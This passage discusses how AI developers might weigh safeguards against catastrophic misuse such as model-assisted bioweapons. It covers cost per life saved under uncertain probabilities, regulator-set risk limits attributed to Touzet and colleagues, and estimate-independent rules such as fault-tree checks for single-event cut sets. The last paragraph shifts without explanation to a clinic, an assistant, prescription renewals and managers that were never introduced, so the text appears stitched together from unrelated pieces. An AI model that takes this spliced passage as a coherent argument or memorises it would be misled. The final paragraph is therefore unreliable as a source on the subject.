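Cost per harm prevented stops being useful when nobody can say how likely the harm is. Suppose a company that builds language models is considering a safeguard that costs £1 million a year and would halve the chance that someone uses the company's model to start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. If that chance is one in 1,000 a year, the safeguard saves five lives a year on average, at £200,000 each. If the chance is one in ten million, each life saved costs £2 billion. Experts could reasonably defend either probability, so the company could justify almost any decision by choosing between them.

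Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could set limits on acceptable risk in advance and compare developers' risk models with them. They leave the level of the limits to policymakers. Regulator-set limits would stop a developer from choosing its own standard, but the regulator would still need an estimate of the risk, and the estimates here differ by a factor of ten thousand.

Some rules do not depend on the estimate. A company can require a safeguard whenever its model can give serious help with a biological weapon, however few people might want such help. It can also require that no single failure be enough to cause the catastrophe, and look for violations by searching its fault trees for single-event cut sets. Because such rules can commit a company to spending heavily on a danger that never existed, someone has to decide which harms are severe enough to qualify.

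The clinic could adopt such a rule for the few drugs that can kill with one wrong dose. A doctor would write those renewals without the assistant, even if the managers estimated that it would make a fatal error only once in a century. Patients on those drugs would wait longer for their tablets, so the managers would have to keep the list short.
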